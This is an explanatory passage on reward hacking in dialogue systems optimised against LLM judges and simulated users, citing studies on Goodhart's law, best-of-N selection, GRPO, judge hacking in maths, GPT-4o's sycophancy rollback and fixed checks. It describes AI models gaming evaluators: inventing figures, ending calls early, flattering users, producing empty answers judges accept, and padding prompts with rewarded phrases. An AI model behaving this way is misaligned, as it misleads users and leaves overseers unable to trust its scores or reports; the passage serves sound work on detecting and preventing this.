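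Some suitable data already exist, such as ConvApparel's turn-by-turn ratings from the shoppers themselves. A researcher could train one simulator on these ratings and another on ratings that Gemini inferred from the same conversations, then compare both with the ratings of participants left out of training. This would show how much accuracy is lost by using a model to infer users' ratings instead of asking users for them.

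## What happens when a dialogue system is optimised against its evaluator?

A developer can optimise an assistant against an evaluator by training it with reinforcement learning, keeping the highest-scoring of several versions, or having a model rewrite the assistant's instructions until the score rises. When the score rises but the conversations stay the same or get worse, researchers call it reward hacking.

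The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces the problem partly to information lost in scoring. People care about accuracy, tone, honesty and much else, but an evaluator reduces these to one number, so very different replies can get the same score. Suppose Mei Davis asks how much the exchange would save. A judge that can't see the database might give the same score whether the system looks up the amount or invents a plausible one. Inventing it takes less work, so training may favour that.

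### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail once it becomes a target.

The regressional form comes from random error in the scores. A developer who tests twenty versions of a prompt on fifty conversations each and picks the highest-scoring one will probably choose a version that was partly lucky, and its score will drop in the next test.

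In the extremal form, a relation that holds in the usual range breaks down outside it. One apology after a mistake may please customers and raise the judge's score. If the score keeps rising with every further apology, training may produce an assistant that apologises in every message, a kind of conversation the developer never saw when checking the judge against people.

The causal form occurs when a developer changes something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. In the flight-booking calls described earlier, shorter calls were usually better, perhaps because less had gone wrong. An assistant rewarded for short calls could learn to end them early and leave customers without a flight.

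In the adversarial form, someone who knows the measure exploits it for other aims. For example, a company could tune its assistant to give answers that the judge behind a public leaderboard scores highly, knowing that its customers have different preferences. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because it reinforces any behaviour that the judge rewards.

These forms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Testing on more conversations reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it does not help the customers whose calls ended early.

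### How much of a high score is real?

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score M as the sum of the true quality G and an error ξ:

M = G + ξ.

Suppose a system's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. If a developer picks a system with a score of 2, its quality and error each have an expected value of 1, because they have the same distribution and add up to 2. The system's expected quality is therefore half its score.

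More generally, a system with score m has an expected quality of

m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

If the error has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality for a score of 2 is 0.5.

Choosing by score still helps here, because a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". But the score becomes less and less useful for telling the best systems apart. With equal variances of 1, score and quality correlate at 0.71 across all systems, but only at about 0.37 among those that score above 2. This fits the customer-service study, in which a judge ranked 25 assistants almost correctly but often chose the wrong one when two were close.

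The result changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose one reply in a thousand triggers a fault that makes the judge give full marks, whatever the reply's quality. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of four replies, the fault will hardly ever matter. Among 5,000 replies, there is a 99% chance that at least one triggers it, so the top-scoring reply will probably be of only average quality, which is worse than the developer would usually get by choosing from four.

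Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the largest errors occur where quality is lowest, and expected quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. A dialogue system could come close to this if the judge rewarded confident claims of success and the assistant made its most confident claims when it had failed.

One common brake on reinforcement learning is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

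objective = reward − β · D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for its replies have changed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how much the model can change to exploit flaws in the evaluator, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that when extreme rewards are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with a small penalty and still have a low true reward. The reinforcement-learning experiments with language models below used no such penalty or a very small one, so they show what happens when the model is barely constrained.

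### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can optimise against a judge without training anything, by having the assistant write several answers and sending the one the judge scores highest. A judge that agrees well with people overall may still be bad at picking the best of several answers to the same question. Here are made-up ratings for two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one.

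| | Easy question, answer A | Easy question, answer B | Hard question, answer A | Hard question, answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's because both give lower scores to the answers to the hard question, but the judge picks the worse answer to each question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers, and GPT-5 scored each one from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. To measure the practical value of the judge, Landesberg used

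recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice).

The judge achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over choosing at random (a recovery of 21.0%). It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the developer has to choose at random and will get a quality of 0.74 on average.

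Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers. The reference scores came from an earlier evaluation project rather than new human ratings, so it is unclear how much better the chosen answers would seem to people.

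The same weakness matters for training. Many recent studies use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer with reward R gets an advantage of

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the group average removes the effect of a judge scoring every answer to a hard prompt low, so only its ranking of answers to the same prompt affects what the model learns. The judge's overall correlation with people may be a poor measure of how well it ranks those answers. Landesberg didn't test training, but a developer who plans to train against a judge should measure its agreement with people within each prompt.

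### An assistant that fits its simulator too well

Even a reward computed without an LLM judge can reinforce the wrong behaviour if the simulated user is too predictable. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on generated tasks similar to τ-bench's, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward came from a fixed comparison between the agent's database and the correct one.

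To test whether an agent could still exploit the simulated customer, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with the simulator's temperature set to either 0.1 or 1.0. Temperature controls how random the simulator's choice of words is, so the customer responds in nearly the same way each time at 0.1 and varies its wording more at 1.0.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On shop tasks, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's scores held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

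The decline didn't appear when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in testing as well as in training. A developer who used one simulator for both would have missed it.

Zeng and colleagues think the agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from its simulator. The scores fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the agent had simply practised too little with other ways of talking. The experiment shows a loss of skill with another simulator, but because no people played the customer, it doesn't show whether the agent also lost skill with people.

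The same problem could also affect the paper's main result. The best *LOGIGEN* agent passed 79.5% of τ²-bench, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from, and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and this test. The researchers used the higher temperature, which makes the problem less likely, but a score with a different simulator would be more convincing.

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to vary a simulator. A developer can also use several simulators that work differently. *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) did this for a restaurant-search system, using three agenda-based simulators and three built on neural networks. When tested with one of the agenda-based simulators, systems trained with agenda-based simulators succeeded much more often than systems trained with neural ones.

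Training with several simulators gave better results than training with one, both in automatic tests and with people. The advantage also held for simulators that weren't used in training. One version of the method trains the system more often with the simulators it handles badly, while still using the others enough to keep its performance on them from declining.

These simulators are much older than today's language models, but they did behave differently from one another. Three current chat models might add less variety than six such simulators, since most chat models are similarly polite and talkative.

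### A simulated person who talks too much

An LLM judge can also spoil a simulator's training. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained a small Qwen model to predict the next message in everyday conversations between two people, so the model plays a person rather than an assistant.

In one approach, an LLM judge compared the model's message with the real one and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the same information. In the other, training raised the probability that the model assigned to the real messages. The researchers tried both approaches with and without letting the model reason before it wrote.

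The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The next table shows two other measures. The first is the average log-probability the model gave to real messages, where closer to zero is better. The second is how often two annotators preferred the model's message to the real one, without knowing which was which. A model as good as the real speakers would reach 50%.

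| Training | Log-probability of real messages | Model's message preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Predicting real messages | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predicting real messages, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The models trained against the judge wrote long, over-agreeable messages full of needless affirmations and side details. The scoring rule explains why, since a message that contains everything in the real one and much more can still get full marks for completeness. Reasoning made the model better at whichever task it was trained on, so it helped when the model learned from real messages and did the most damage when it learned from the judge.

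The human test used only 100 samples, but zero wins is too extreme to be bad luck. It is less clear how far the result applies to other judges, because this judge was the same small model the researchers were training. Training on a similarity score also doesn't always produce results this poor. In the study of Turing rewards described earlier, simulators trained with a reward for similar content wrote replies that people mistook for real ones about half the time.

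One safeguard is to learn from real messages instead of a judge's opinion of them. Another is to collect fresh human ratings during training. Here 100 comparisons revealed a failure while the judge's score was rising. A modest sample can also test a claimed improvement. Suppose the judge reports that an assistant's pass rate rose from 70% to 85%, while people pass 65% of 200 conversations before training and 66% of 200 new ones afterwards. The 95% interval for the change in people's pass rate is about −8 to +10 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the assistant improved but rules out the 15-point gain that the judge reported.

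### When users' approval was the target

Human ratings can also be a flawed target. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

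The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this behaviour in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

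A thumbs-up records how the user felt about a reply at that moment. Someone told that their risky plan is brilliant may feel good about the reply but regret it a month later. Good help usually earns approval, but so does agreeing with people without helping them, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

More ratings of the same kind would not have prevented the release. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

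Fresh ratings therefore need to measure something that the reward doesn't. A developer could ask raters whether the assistant pointed out an obvious flaw in the user's plan, or ask users again a week later whether the advice was any good. Like the Netflix reviewers' comments, the testers' remarks pointed to a fault that the ratings had missed. OpenAI said it would in future let such concerns block a release even when the numbers look good. One episode is weak evidence that this works, but the testers' warning was correct.

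### The judge's approval and the right answer

Conversations rarely have an answer key, so it is hard to measure how far a judge's approval of them departs from the truth. The following two studies are about mathematics, where problems do have answer keys, and both train small models.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. The reward came from a judge that saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge and tested each on 200 problems kept out of training. The table shows some results for the smaller model. The middle columns give the share of wrong answers during training that the judge accepted.

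| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted after 100–150 steps | Test accuracy at the start | Test accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.8% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Answer key | – | – | 33% | 32% |

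Judges accepted more test answers after training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. But average test accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. Many of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, including one where every step was right except the final addition.

The judge may not be the cause in every case. When Wang rewarded the models for matching the answer key, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), but the smaller model still showed no clear gain, so its training may have been too short or too weak. The tests were also too small to rule out slight improvements when the judges supplied the reward.

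Among the three Qwen judges, the larger ones accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. But size did not reliably predict this across model families, as the table shows for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even the best judge went from accepting about one wrong answer in six to accepting nearly half, so its false-positive rate before training was a poor predictor of its rate afterwards.

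Accuracy on the training problems could have misled a developer too, because it rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. During training, the models choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same problem can vary. In the four combinations Wang checked, the models had mostly become more consistent at giving the answer that was already their most likely one, with no detectable gain in how many problems they could solve.

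These results support keeping at least one evaluator out of training. Wang's answer key and the GPT-4.1 customer in *LOGIGEN* were both evaluators of this kind. In most dialogue tasks the nearest equivalent is a second LLM judge, but it may miss the same faults as the first, and it stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between versions of the system.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

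Before training, a developer can check which mistakes the judge accepts, but the list may be long. The mistake that the judge accepts most readily isn't necessarily the one that training will reinforce, because a mistake can't earn reward until the model happens to produce it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a single number, the exposure:

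exposure = N · p · FPR.

N is the number of responses in each training step, p is the share of them that contain the flaw, and FPR is the share of flawed responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Their product is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

As an invented example, suppose an assistant produces 256 replies per training step. It opens 10% of them with flattery, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of these. In another 2%, it claims to have done something that it hasn't, and the judge passes 90% of those. The exposures are 7.7 for flattery and 4.6 for false claims, so training is likely to reinforce flattery first, even though the judge is much worse at catching false claims.

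The researchers tested the idea on maths problems. Their judges compared the model's answer with the correct one, and some accepted answers with no real content. The model almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 of 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, and then trained it with seven judges.

At least one kind of empty answer took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In six further runs, the researchers used two kinds of empty answer and chose them so that the one with higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two factors. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were correct.

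The flaws affected training only on hard problems because of how GRPO calculates an advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and the judge accepts only an empty one. That answer's advantage is about 2.5, but it falls to about 0.9 if the judge also accepts three good answers. This suggests that, with a fallible judge, the riskiest dialogue tasks to train on are those the assistant nearly always fails, especially impossible ones, where any reward is undeserved.

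Auditing a judge before training requires far fewer responses than training does. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses per model, about 5% of what one training run produces, and measured how often the judge accepted each kind of empty answer. An audit can also show that a judge doesn't have the flaws being tested for. One judge accepted each of the 14 kinds at most 0.4% of the time, and no model trained against that judge learned to exploit a flaw.

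However, the prediction covers only the first flaw. In four runs, the researchers blocked one kind of empty answer with a fixed rule, and each time another kind became common. In several other runs, a second flaw later replaced the first. A developer would therefore have to repeat the audit as the assistant changes.

It is also uncertain how well this works without planted flaws. In three runs with a model that hadn't learned to write empty answers, nothing went wrong within 300 steps. Dialogue is harder to audit because an audit can only count flaws somebody has thought of. An empty answer is easy to recognise, but flattery is a matter of degree and can increase slightly at every step.

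### Fixed checks and held-out cases

Similar failures occur without reinforcement learning when one model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several from work on contracts and computer code. In one, a model edited a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to experts' ratings. The editing model replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving scores, so the testing program recorded a 3 for everything. Because the experts' average was fairly close to 3, the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the broken judge as the best version.

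In another case, an agent's instructions gained a set phrase full of words that the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding problems in contracts.

Wahi adds fixed checks that an LLM's approval can't override. They confirm, for example, that the output still has the right format, and they undo any change that lowers the pass rate. One test case is deliberately impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign that the agent got the answers some other way. Over roughly 50 rounds of editing, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. This shows that they caught real problems, but Wahi doesn't compare the results with those of the same loop without the checks.

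A shop could apply the same principle to protect Mei Davis by having its software block a return until the customer has confirmed it, however convincing the assistant's messages are. *LOGIGEN* similarly builds rules into the database, which rejects any forbidden change the agent attempts. But a fixed check protects only what it covers. *LOGIGEN*'s reward was also a fixed check, and the agent still learned to depend on one simulator.

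For qualities that no fixed rule can test, a developer can try to make the judge harder to fool. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly revise a judge's rubric using τ-bench runs with known outcomes. On new runs, the false-positive rate was 11.5% with the revised rubric and 17.3% with a general one. That is a reduction of a third, or three conversations, though the paper describes it as about half. Overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly. Quinn and colleagues didn't train an agent against the new rubric, and in Wang's experiments a judge's false-positive rate rose sharply once training began.

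Tuning a judge to fit human scores is also optimisation, and it can fail in the same way. Wahi reports a judge that matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 code projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or about 41%.

Overfitting is the obvious explanation for the fall, but errors in model-generated labels may also have contributed. Senior engineers scored 15 of the projects, and a model adjusted to agree with those engineers scored the other 39.

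Cases kept out of tuning can reveal overfitting if there are enough of them. In Wahi's largest test, an agent's pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used to improve it and by 10.5 points on 19 others. The second rise amounts to only two more passes, so chance could easily account for it, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement was real. For the code judge, engineers could score some of the other 39 projects to show how much of the fall came from overfitting and how much from the labels.
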